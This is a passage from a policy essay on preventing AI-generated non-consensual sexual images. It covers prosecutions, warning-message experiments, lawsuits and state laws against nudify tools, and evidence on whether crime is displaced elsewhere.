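American prosecutors have shown that they can identify offenders when they try. *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, describes the April 2026 conviction of an Ohio man who had used more than 100 AI models to make sexual images of women and minors. He was not hard to find because he had sent texts and voicemails to a woman who complained, and local police questioned him two days after her complaint, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*.

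Investigators can also trace people who never contact their victims. Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026) reports that investigators used account records, internet addresses and social media activity to identify two suspects. Prosecutors accuse one of them of posting 113 albums of about 50 women, which drew nearly a million views. Borders make investigations harder but don't always prevent arrests. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries* describes how the department shared evidence with French authorities under an international cybercrime treaty, which led to an arrest in Nice.

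Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a July report in which Court Watch counted three successful federal prosecutions, each of a man who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would work as well against a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images of one person. Federal prosecutors have limited time, so a case with 50 victims is an obvious choice. But a typical offender who reads about such a case may reasonably conclude that he would not be prosecuted.

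Detection is more routine for images of children, because American platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make such material, in some cases after X reported them. Platforms have no comparable duty to report images of adults, so they can delete a fake of a woman without reporting the account and still comply with the Act.

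Requiring platforms to search for abusive images could help some offenders escape conviction. American courts accept evidence that a company found by searching voluntarily, but if the government forced the search, a defendant can argue that the police needed a warrant. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) contends that an FTC settlement with a large platform over child abuse material has put prosecutions at risk for this reason.

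### The price of less anonymity

Requiring a verified name for every account would make it easier to identify offenders, and the loss of anonymity might deter some of them, as Caller-ID seems to have deterred obscene callers. But many social network users need anonymity for lawful reasons, including women hiding from violent husbands, gay teenagers in hostile families and employees reporting misconduct. Verified names would also put sex workers at risk, as false removal requests already do.

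From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of one company's services. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year, partly because there was little sign that it had reduced illegal posts. Most Koreans who post abuse may not be comparable to men who make sexual fakes, but the theft shows that a large store of verified names can expose the personal details of people who have done nothing wrong.

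A platform can increase offenders' risk of being caught without collecting names from everyone. It already holds email addresses, login times and internet addresses, which were enough to find the suspects in the American cases. It could keep these records for a fixed period, preserve them when it removes an intimate image, and hand them over only on a court order. Users would remain anonymous to each other, including to people who want to harm them. Offenders who hide their internet address would escape, but pupils and jealous colleagues seldom do so. They are also the most likely to be deterred by a message that the platform has kept a record of who posted the picture.

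## Warnings and clear rules: removing the excuses offenders give themselves

Many offenders have to convince themselves that they are doing nothing very bad. In 1957 the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young delinquents mostly share ordinary moral views but get around them with ready-made excuses, such as denying that anyone was hurt or claiming that the victim brought it on herself. They called these excuses techniques of neutralisation. The measures in the "remove excuses" column of Cornish and Clarke's table build on this idea and are meant to take the excuse away just before the person acts.

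In interviews and on forums, people defend AI sexual images with four excuses in particular. Friends and forum members often reinforce these excuses.

| Excuse | How other people reinforce it | Technique | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is only a fake | They laugh at the picture | Alert conscience | An image editor answers a request to undress someone with a short notice about the effect on victims |
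| It is like Photoshop | They discuss it as a technical hobby | Set rules | An app bans sexual edits of real people by any method |
| Everyone does it | They post their own | Post instructions | A notice beside the upload button gives the rule, and adds that very few people do this |
| She posted the photo | They pass her pictures around | Assist compliance | The editor offers to send her a request for permission |

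"Everyone does it" is the easiest excuse to disprove, since only 5 per cent of the people in the British police survey had made a deepfake of any kind. But a national figure may not persuade a boy whose friends have each posted one. Rules are difficult for a different reason. The law varies by country, so a single worldwide notice about it would be wrong in some places. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing a fake of an adult, whereas the Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes that recent British legislation covers both making and sharing one.

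Appeals to conscience could also backfire. A man who wants to humiliate a former partner may be pleased to learn how much fakes hurt victims, so a warning that he could be identified would suit him better.

### Three experiments with a fake website

The best evidence that a warning can stop somebody comes from Australia, where a team that included Richard Wortley built a fitness website for young men and placed fake adverts among the real ones. Visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

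For *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues used adverts for "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. They randomly assigned the 419 people who clicked to one of five groups. Of the 100 who saw no warning, 73 per cent tried to enter the advertised site, compared with 50 per cent of the 180 who first saw a message about police monitoring or the criminal law. Messages about harm had smaller effects that could have been due to chance, according to Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*.

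The team's next experiment is much closer to image abuse. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded his own sexual picture of a woman. Of roughly 29,000 visitors to the fitness site, 528 clicked on the advert. Some went straight to the fake site, and others first saw a full-screen warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Australia's online safety regulator endorsed the warning. One version added a nine-second animation of a man uploading a picture and being arrested.

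| Group | People | Continued past the warning | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | – | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 (55%) | 76 (43%) |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 (47%) | 94 (38%) |

The odds of giving up were about twice as high with the text warning as with no warning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.2) and about two and a half times as high with the animation (1.5 to 3.9). The two warnings did not differ significantly from each other. Of the people who clicked past a warning, 79 per cent then tried to enter, compared with 64 per cent of the unwarned people who reached the same page, so the warnings seem to have put off the less committed.

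Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that the warnings caused the difference, but it is less clear why they worked. The control group saw no screen, so some people may have given up just because a full-screen notice interrupted them. The experiment also measured attempts to enter a site, and some of the people trying to enter probably wanted the pornography and did not intend to upload anything.

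A third experiment, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), assigned 474 men to four groups. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that messages offering confidential help put off about as many men as threatening ones did. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime prevention research, rates online warning messages "effective", but the experiments it describes come from this one group of researchers.

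A vaguer warning was less effective elsewhere. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 24,000 users of an online communication platform. Messages about sexual grooming changed women's behaviour but had no effect on men's. The messages used the same indirect wording for potential victims and potential offenders, so a man planning to groom someone could easily assume that they were meant for somebody else.

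### Warnings on search engines and a pornography site

Companies already show warnings on a very large scale. CARE's *70 million people warned about searches for child abuse material* (2026) reports figures from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity, that amount to more than 95,000 warnings a day over two years. The number of warnings does not show how many people stopped.

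The Independent reported on an early study by Chad Steel, a professor at George Mason University, which found that searches for child abuse material fell by 67 per cent after Google and Microsoft introduced new controls. Warnings can't explain the whole drop. It began in July 2013, but Google did not launch its warning box until that November, and the companies were also blocking material. Steel cautioned that people were still using unfiltered search engines in countries such as Russia.

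Google has since tested a change of wording. Until February 2025 the box above the results mostly told people how to report abuse material. The new version put confidential help first and kept the warning about the law. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine countries that got the new box with five that had no box at all. They measured how often someone who had made one such search made another in the same session, and calculated:

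effect = (after − before) in the nine countries − (after − before) in the five

The subtraction removes any trend that all the countries shared. Repeat searching fell 3.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0) more than it otherwise would have. This is only the effect of improving the wording of an existing warning, so the warning as a whole may have a larger effect. But Google did not choose the countries at random, several of the researchers work for the company, and a person who closed Google and opened a different search engine would count as a success.

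Pornhub, a large pornography site, began warning British users who searched for child abuse material in February 2021. In March 2022 it added a chatbot with prewritten answers that directed them to a confidential helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that 82 per cent of the 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one. This figure may overstate how many people stopped after a warning, because a session covered one browser's activity while it kept the same tracking cookie. A man who cleared his cookies and searched again would count as two people who had each stopped. The researchers also had no data from before the warning to show how many people would have searched only once anyway.

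Switching the chatbot off for a month gave a slightly better comparison. Searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101 per cent of all searches in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, to 0.080 per cent in July 2022, when it was running, then rose to 0.088 per cent in July 2023, when it was off. The chatbot may therefore have helped a little, though Pornhub had also reworded the warning twice in the weeks before July 2023. Few people followed the chatbot's advice. It appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website, or one for every 5,700 appearances.

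Wording matters more for getting people to seek help. Ó Ciardha and colleagues worked with a dark-web search engine that blocks searches for abuse material and shows a link to a self-help programme instead. On seven days in autumn 2025, the site showed one of nine randomly chosen messages for each of 162,873 blocked searches. A neutral message led to a click 12 per cent of the time. All eight others drew more clicks, and the most effective, about the harm to children, raised the odds of a click by 76 per cent, to a click rate of nearly 20 per cent. The proportion of searches that the site blocked did not detectably change.

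Messages about harm did best where threats of detection are least believable, while messages about the law and the police did best on the ordinary web. One study measured clicks for help and the other measured attempts to enter a site, so the comparison is suggestive at most. If the pattern holds, a nudify warning should probably mention detection, provided the company actually keeps records.

### From these studies to a classmate's photograph

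No published trial seems to have tested a warning on people who search for nudify tools or ask an image generator to undress someone. In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Rao and Thakur (2025) examine warnings for people who search for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, and say this use of search is under-studied. Pornhub already shows warnings on searches that suggest an interest in such images, but the evaluation of its warnings covered only child abuse material.

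A warning might work better or worse on a pupil about to upload a classmate's photograph than on the men in these studies. It might work better because he may not know that the picture he is about to make is child sexual abuse material, so the warning could tell him something new. He also probably thinks of it as a joke, which a serious notice might spoil. It might work worse because his friends may be watching, whereas the men in the Australian experiments were probably alone. The search warnings that researchers have tested also appeared where the company had already removed or blocked the abuse material. A warning above a list of working nudify tools would be a much weaker measure.

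The operator of a nudify tool has no reason to show a warning, so another company has to. Each possible place has its limits:

- A search page would miss the many visitors who go straight to a nudify site's address.
- An app store that recognises a nudify app should remove it, which leaves warnings for general photo editors that some customers misuse.
- A payment page comes late, since most tools give away the first images. A processor that knows what the seller does should close the account.
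- A chatbot's refusal reaches the user when he has just uploaded the photograph and asked for the edit.

The chatbot's refusal looks like the best place for a warning. A bare refusal addresses none of the excuses, and the user may assume the filter is just prudish. The chatbot could add that the request is for a sexual picture of a real person, that making one of anybody under 18 is a crime, and that the company keeps a record of such requests. It could also link to advice for people who have already made a fake and regret it, which would be a form of assisting compliance.

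A chatbot's developer could test this cheaply and without much ethical difficulty, because nobody in the trial would receive an image. The developer would randomly assign each account whose request the chatbot refused to one of four groups. One group would see only a refusal, and the others would see a refusal with a message about the law and records, a message about harm, or neutral text of the same length. The neutral text would make it possible to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the interruption, which the Australian experiments could not do. The main result would be the share of people in each group who asked for a similar picture within a week.

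Suppose that 40 per cent would ask again after a plain refusal (an invented figure) and that the developer wants to be able to detect a fall to 36 per cent, about the size of the effect that Google found. With the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.64] ÷ (0.40 − 0.36)² ≈ 2,300

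Four groups would need about 9,200 people, or somewhat more to allow for comparing several messages at once. Grok received far more requests than that every day in early January 2026. A search engine could run the same trial on nudify searches after removing the tools from everyone's results. Neither company would see whether users went to a different service, so researchers would need to record the browsing of some volunteers.

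### Pupils and schools

The Australian participants were all meant to be adults, for legal and ethical reasons. Prichard and colleagues argue that the results of the image-sharing experiment probably apply to 15- to 17-year-olds, who abuse images in similar ways to adults. They acknowledge an earlier study in which teenagers thought a warning that "police may be called" less effective than adults did, perhaps because they believed it less. They expect a plain statement of the law to be more credible, which is reasonable but untested.

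Schools can reach pupils before they open an app that makes sexual images. *Explaining peer-generated AI-CSAM* (2026), a criminological article on young people who make these images of one another, treats the images as sexual harm directed particularly at girls. If that is right, teaching pupils only about the law leaves out a large part of the problem, which is how boys talk about girls when no teacher is there.

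An experiment on sexual harassment and dating violence in 30 New York middle schools, reported by Bruce Taylor, Nan Stein and colleagues in 2013, suggests the same. The researchers randomly assigned schools to classroom lessons, changes around the building, both or neither. The lessons covered the law and the consequences for perpetrators. The building changes included posters, written orders to keep away from a particular pupil, and more staff in places that pupils had marked on a map as unsafe. Six months later, pupils reported less sexual violence in schools that had made the building changes, with or without lessons, while lessons alone made no clear difference. This is encouraging for situational prevention, though schools cannot post teachers in a group chat as they can in a corridor.

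The nearest equivalent for AI images would be a rule that pupils and staff agree on in advance, a quick way to report a picture, and an adult who acts the same day. Friends reinforce all four excuses, so the school also needs to reach the pupils who receive the picture. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025) evaluated a British campaign, Think Before You Share, that aimed to help teenagers resist pressure to share their own or anyone else's images, with separate messages for three audiences. The campaign addresses sharing, which is how a boy who wants his friends' approval gets it. But no published evaluation seems to have measured whether any school programme reduces the number of AI fakes that pupils make. Quayle (2020), in *Prevention, disruption and deterrence of online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, made a similar criticism of the whole field, and argued for changing online environments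 because changing people's behaviour is difficult and expensive.

### When a warning advertises the tool

Some pupils may first hear of nudify apps in an assembly about them, and for those pupils the assembly could act as a prompt, in Wortley's sense.

Google's data include an accidental example of publicity driving searches. In March 2025, Danish police arrested a former politician in a case about child abuse material, and four of the five fastest-rising searches in Denmark that week concerned the case. Umbach and colleagues think that people following the news made enough relevant searches to distort their comparison for two weeks. Most of these people were presumably curious and didn't want to see abuse, and Google's filters would have kept it from them. Curiosity about nudify tools is more dangerous because the search results often include the tools.

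The risk that a warning will give someone the idea depends mostly on who sees it. A warning that appears after someone has asked a chatbot to undress a classmate cannot do so. A poster or a notice on every photo upload could, so general messages should leave out the names of tools and how they work. Teachers can talk about what to do when a fake of a classmate arrives in a group chat, which is useful both to pupils who have never heard of the apps and to those who have used them. Search engines should remove the tools from their results before schools start talking about them.

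## Getting companies to act: requests, lawsuits and bans on the tools

App stores, card networks and web hosts can make image abuse harder, but they lose nothing when it goes ahead. The woman in the picture suffers the harm, and a store that sells a nudify app collects a commission. Situational prevention is easier when the business that can prevent a crime also suffers from it. For example, thieves in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, were taking appliances from new houses that were still empty, so police asked builders to wait until a buyer had moved in before fitting them. Several builders agreed, and thefts in the area fell.

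UltraViolet (2026), a letter from 54 American campaign groups to the state attorneys general, argues that Apple and Google tolerate these apps because of the money. The amounts look too small to explain much. The apps on the Tech Transparency Project's January list had earned $117 million in their lifetimes, so the two stores' commission was at most about $35 million. Apple alone sells over $400 billion of goods and services a year. The stores more likely do little because they gain nothing by doing more. Testing apps costs money, a mistaken removal angers a developer, and victims can rarely make a company pay. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that a federal judge dismissed victims' claims against Apple in a case about stored images of real abuse, but said the victims "deserve better" and called on the company and lawmakers to act.

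### Goldstein's ladder

Police have long faced a similar problem with bars, motels and landlords. Herman Goldstein, an American law professor, developed problem-oriented policing, in which officers study a specific problem closely and design a response to it. In *Shifting and Sharing Responsibility for Public Safety Problems*, Scott and Goldstein (2005) observe that many problems reach the police "through the default of others". The guide's chapter *Methods for Shifting and Sharing Responsibility for Public Safety Problems*, published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists ten ways to make those others act, roughly from least to most coercive. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent for image abuse.

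| Method | Police example | Image abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Educate | Manuals and seminars for landlords | Safety by Design recommendations for AI developers |
| Ask informally | Builders delay fitting appliances | Attorneys general write to search and payment companies |
| Confront with evidence | Licensing officials show bar owners how many drunk drivers they had served | San Francisco sends Apple and Google a list of apps |
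| Involve an existing organisation | A constable refers a scrap yard that sold stolen cars to the environmental agency | Domain registrars help to take nudify sites offline |
| Create a new organisation | A hiring centre for day labourers | StopNCII's shared list of hashes |
| Shame | Local media expose badly run taverns | The Tech Transparency Project names the stores |
| Withdraw police services | Officers stop attending petrol thefts at stations that refuse to take payment first | None |
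| Charge fees | Owners pay for repeated false burglar alarms | None aimed at this abuse |
| Press for legislation | Alarm companies must check an alarm before calling the police | Minnesota bans nudification services |
| Sue | Oakland sues a motel chain's parent company over drug dealing and prostitution | San Francisco sues the owners of nudify sites |

The guide suggests starting with the gentler methods and moving to stronger ones only if those fail. It also warns that many of its examples come from the police's own reports, and that few of the initiatives have had a rigorous independent evaluation.

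Withdrawing police services would not work against image abuse, because victims would lose protection and the company would not notice. Fees could work in principle. A state could bill an app store each time an outside test finds a nudify app in it, as Halton, Ontario, made a disorderly dance club pay for the extra policing it needed. A legal duty to act may work better, as Salt Lake City's experience with false alarms suggests. The city first charged for false alarms, which reduced police call-outs, and then required alarm companies to check each alarm themselves, which nearly eliminated the call-outs.

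### The attorneys general's letters

On 22 August 2025, the State Attorneys General (2025) sent one letter about payments to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, and another about search to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, attorneys general from both parties joined, representing 47 states and territories. They asked each company to describe what it was already doing about AI-made intimate images and to commit to doing more.

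The search letter contains the stronger argument. In it, the attorneys general point out that searches for how to build a bomb mostly return official and scientific pages, and searches for ways to commit suicide return helplines. Searches for nudify apps returned the tools themselves and ranked lists of them, without a warning. The search companies could therefore already do what the attorneys general were asking. In the other letter, they asked payment companies to look for nudify sellers on their networks instead of waiting for reports.

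There is little sign that the letters changed much. Payments Dive reported that five of the six payment companies did not immediately respond to its request for comment. In May 2026 the campaign group UltraViolet wrote that the companies had ignored the attorneys general. Its claim is consistent with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's findings that year, when Google, Bing and Yahoo still listed the tools on their first page of results and nudify sites still displayed card logos. Nobody measured search results or payment options in the same way before and after the letters, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

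The attorneys general gave no deadline, named no sites for the companies to drop and made no threats. A company could satisfy them by describing its existing policy. Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote to xAI about Grok in late January 2026, but that letter cannot have prompted the refusals X had announced on 14 January.

### San Francisco's lawsuit against nudify sites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited nudify websites, which had received over 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Two of his lawyers, both mothers of teenage girls, had read about schoolgirls targeted with nudified images. Chiu says he was surprised that nobody had sued before (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

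The city attorney was better placed to sue than a victim. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) quotes Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, explaining that the images carry no marks linking them to the site that made them, so a woman who finds a fake of herself seldom knows whom to sue. The city sued on behalf of the people of California, partly under a law against unfair business practices. It could rely on what the sites offered, including one that presented itself as an alternative to "taking her out on dates", without having to link a particular picture to a particular site.

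By June 2025, ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some domain registrars had helped take sites down. One company that had run two sites agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. By February 2026, City Attorney David Chiu counted 11 closures and a second settlement. He also expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant does not respond, against at least three defendants. His office was still trying to deliver the court papers to another defendant.

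Closing 11 sites is a real achievement for one city, but some of them may only have blocked visitors from California and stayed open elsewhere. The $100,000 penalty was small. If 85 sites earn $36 million a year, the top of Indicator's estimate, two average sites would earn $100,000 in about six weeks. The ban on operating again probably matters more, at least for owners whom a Californian court can reach. The market remained large, and traffic to the leading sites was still rising slightly in October 2025.

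### The July 2026 letters to Apple and Google

Chiu next sent legal notices to Apple and Google in July 2026, naming eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's. Developers advertised most of these apps as face-swapping tools. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that he gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply. He also wanted them to stop processing payments for the developers and to run regular reviews to keep replacement apps from appearing.

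Google said it had removed all five apps. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal. The companies responded far more visibly than they had to the attorneys general, probably because Chiu gave them a list, a deadline and a legal threat. But removing 13 named apps is also much easier than cleaning up a search engine. By October the Tech Transparency Project had used test accounts to find dozens of apps in each store that could nudify photos, so the regular reviews either had not started or were not working well.

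The threat depends on an untested legal theory. Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and courts have often extended it to app stores. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that Chiu is trying to avoid this defence by focusing on payments, because the stores process each in-app purchase and keep a share. A 2025 California law extends liability to those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making of such images. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report, adds that Chiu told both companies in his letters that they had been on notice about these payments for almost a year. The attorneys general sent their letters roughly that long ago. If Chiu meant those letters, they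 may now be useful as evidence that the companies knew, even though they achieved little at the time.

California's penalties could outweigh the stores' commissions. TechSpot reports a penalty of at least $25,000 per violation, while Malwarebytes reports up to $25,000. A store earns at most $3 in commission on a $10 purchase. If each purchase counted as a violation with a $25,000 penalty, the expected penalty would exceed the commission once the chance of paying it rose above about one in 8,000 (3 ÷ 25,000). No court has yet accepted the theory, and in December Sherman was still urging attorneys general to take the stores to court. As a sign of what they can win, she points to Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay states $17 billion in a case about social media addiction. AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026) reports that American senators have also threatened to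 legislate if Apple and other companies do not act.

### Laws aimed at the tools

Most American laws on these images punish the person who makes or shares them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reviews 63 laws from 44 states and finds that only five (7.9 per cent) explicitly target technology companies. The California and New York laws concern the removal of images, and the Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas laws concern the tools that make them. The count is probably a little low, since it leaves out California's 2025 law on those who facilitate the abuse. Minnesota passed its ban on the tools as the researchers were finishing.

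The laws differ most in whether a company's liability depends on what its tool was designed for or on what people did with it.

| Law | Whom it binds | What makes them liable | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2026 | Owners and controllers of websites, apps and other services | Use: somebody can nudify a picture with the service | 1 August 2026; an appeals court paused it in October |
| Tennessee, 2025 | Anyone who knowingly possesses, distributes or produces a tool | Design: the tool's purpose is to create the prohibited material | 2025 |
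| Arkansas, 2025 | Providers and developers of image generators | Use, if they lacked reasonable safeguards | 2025 |
| California, 2025 | Anyone who helps, which may include app stores and payment companies | Knowledge or recklessness | January 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 (child abuse image generators) | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | Design: made or adapted for the purpose | Not yet in August 2026 |
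| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Companies that sell AI systems or use them professionally | Design, or a lack of reasonable safeguards | December 2026 |

A design test fits a site that openly sells undressing, but an operator can try to escape it by describing the product as something else, as the developers of the disguised apps did. A use test applies whatever the operator calls the product. However, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that a tool built for nudification might escape the Arkansas law, which has a use test, until somebody uses it. The state's attorney general also has to show which tool made a picture, and victims can rarely tell. Investigators could solve this by testing the tool, but the law would have to protect them.

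MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota as the first state to ban nudification technology outright. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*, owners of the technology must not let users nudify pictures or do it for them, and nobody may advertise such a service. People shown in the pictures can sue, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each access, download or use, so a thousand uses could in theory cost a company $500 million.

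xAI challenged the law as unconstitutional. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused on 4 September to suspend it while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he found that the balance of the two sides' interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". xAI appealed, and on 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. It had been enforceable for two months. A temporary block does not settle whether the law is constitutional, but other states may wait for the answer before copying it.

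The European ban is broader than the British offence because it also covers general-purpose systems that lack reasonable safeguards. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban began to apply only this month, so there is no enforcement yet to judge it by.

### General-purpose tools, free speech and foreign operators

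Opponents of these laws object that almost any image editor can produce a nude, so a ban on nudification could make companies liable for ordinary software. Minnesota's legislators tried to address this by exempting tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from a person who directs the result (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*). The exemption protects conventional photo-editing software but not a general chatbot, which requires no skill.

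A safeguards test, like those in Arkansas and the EU, is fairer to chatbot developers because it gives a defence to a developer whose filter occasionally fails, but not to one that never built a filter. Someone has to decide which safeguards are reasonable, though, and small developers may find that hard to predict. Open-weight models are even harder to handle fairly. If a nudify site runs a model that its developer published years earlier, a court could hold that the developer provided the technology "used to create" the picture. Some developers might stop publishing weights as a result, which would harm researchers and small firms in the ways described earlier.

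The free-speech objection is that a ban on a tool also stops pictures that nobody would complain about, such as an adult's edit of her own photograph. American courts protect image-making as expression and are wary of laws that restrict more of it than necessary. KDHL's *AI Company Fails in Challenge to Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI is appealing on First Amendment grounds. However, the ACLU of Minnesota, the state's main civil-liberties group, supported the ban and approved of civil penalties for the owner of the website or software (*HF 1606*, 2026). Its support doesn't decide the legal question, but it makes the law harder to present as an attack on expression. A legislature could also reduce the legal risk by exempting pictures of people who have agreed to them.

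Foreign operators are the most practical difficulty. San Francisco's defendants include companies registered abroad, and a judgment against a company with no American assets may be worth little. Regulators elsewhere have had some success by making a country not worth the trouble:

- In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered a company in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing Italian users' data through its nudify service.
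- In November 2025 Ofcom fined a nudify operator £50,000 for having no effective age checks, and £5,000 more for not answering its questions. The company, which is also one of the defendants that San Francisco expects to beat by default, had already blocked British visitors.
- In the same month a company whose nudify sites had drawn about 100,000 Australian visitors a month withdrew from Australia after a formal warning from eSafety.

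These cases dealt with one operator at a time. Five months after Ofcom's fine, most of the sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list were still open to British visitors. Ofcom had acted over age checks, and an operator can meet that requirement while still selling adults fakes of other adults.

Laws like California's deal better with foreign operators because they bind the companies that operators depend on. An operator in Hong Kong can ignore a court in San Francisco, but his registrar, app store or card processor may have an office there. The law would apply to a supplier only if it knew about the abuse or was reckless, which protects a host with millions of customers and no reason to suspect a particular one. This requirement also gives suppliers a reason not to look for abuse, unless regulators, charities and victims keep sending them evidence. A formal notice that names the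 service and includes a dated test result is more useful for this than a general appeal to do better.

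## Does the abuse move elsewhere? The evidence on displacement

Even if registrars suspended the nudify sites, app stores tested every image editor, and every chatbot refused to undress people, a man with a powerful computer and an open-weight model could still make the pictures at home, because nobody can recall a file he has already downloaded. Critics conclude that each closure only moves users from an app to a website, then to a forum, and finally to their own machines. Some of this may already be happening. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grow.

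Critics are right that a determined person can carry on, but total abuse would stay the same only if almost everyone did so or if those who moved did more than before. If a closure shuts out 1,000 equally active people and 300 of them continue elsewhere at the same rate, some abuse has been displaced, but the group's total has fallen by 70 per cent.

### What reviews of ordinary crime found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures that had looked for displacement or diffusion. Many had looked for several kinds, making 572 checks in all, of which 26 per cent found signs of displacement and 27 per cent found signs of diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the figures for each type. The second column of the table adds an example from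 image abuse.

| What changes | Possible example for image abuse | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A user goes from one nudify site to another | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | He shares a real intimate picture instead of a fake | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | He picks a classmate whose photographs are public | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | He runs a model at home instead of using an app | 49 | 22% | 12% |
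| Time | He waits until he is home from school | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All types | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The near tie between displacement and diffusion in the bottom row depends on the first row, which covers place. In the 300 checks that did not concern place, displacement appeared 28 per cent of the time and diffusion 17 per cent. Diffusion may therefore be less common for the changes of method and target that worry critics of measures against image abuse. The figure for targets is relevant to private accounts. If one woman's account is private, an extortionist who can use any woman's photograph can pick somebody else, but a man who wants to humiliate his former partner cannot.

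These percentages are shares of checks, not of crimes, so they do not mean that a quarter of the prevented crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could compare displacement with the fall in crime in the target area for only 13 of the studies. When crime moved to places nearby, the increase there was on average smaller than the fall. Most of the other evaluations were too weak for this comparison, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers in *Appendix A* to treat the percentages as a general guide.

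Other reviews had similar findings. In 1993, John Eck found little or no displacement in 30 of 33 studies. In 1994, René Hesseling found none in 40 per cent of 55 studies, so most reported at least some. Later reviews, most of them covering police patrols and crackdowns, pooled effect sizes instead of counting studies. They found that nearby areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. For schemes covering larger areas, the pooled results showed no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits.

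### Why moving online may be easier

Street offenders are less likely to move to a new place the further it is from their usual surroundings, a pattern criminologists call familiarity decay. This distance matters little online, where a user whose usual nudify site has closed can open another in seconds and use the same photograph.

A boy whose nudify site closes can switch to another only if he knows it exists. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a shop known for selling alcohol to under-age customers. If it closes, they probably won't go to the next shop, because most shops would refuse them and they may not know which ones wouldn't. A boy looking for a nudify tool, however, has been able to find one through a search engine, often from a ranked list. How many casual users move may therefore depend on whether search companies have cleaned up their results before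 a popular site closes.

The user may also have to open a new account, pay again, and trust an unknown operator with his card details. Running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience. These obstacles are small compared with learning to rob a different kind of shop, but they may matter to someone who was only mildly interested.

Displacement is also harder to detect online. An evaluator of a street crime measure can count crimes in the surrounding neighbourhoods, but there is no obvious equivalent for a website, and the police have no record of most fakes. Similarly, the Center concedes that the reviews may understate displacement because some offenders move to places without data or to offences that few people report. A study that finds no displacement of image abuse may therefore have missed it.

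### From Reddit to MrDeepFakes

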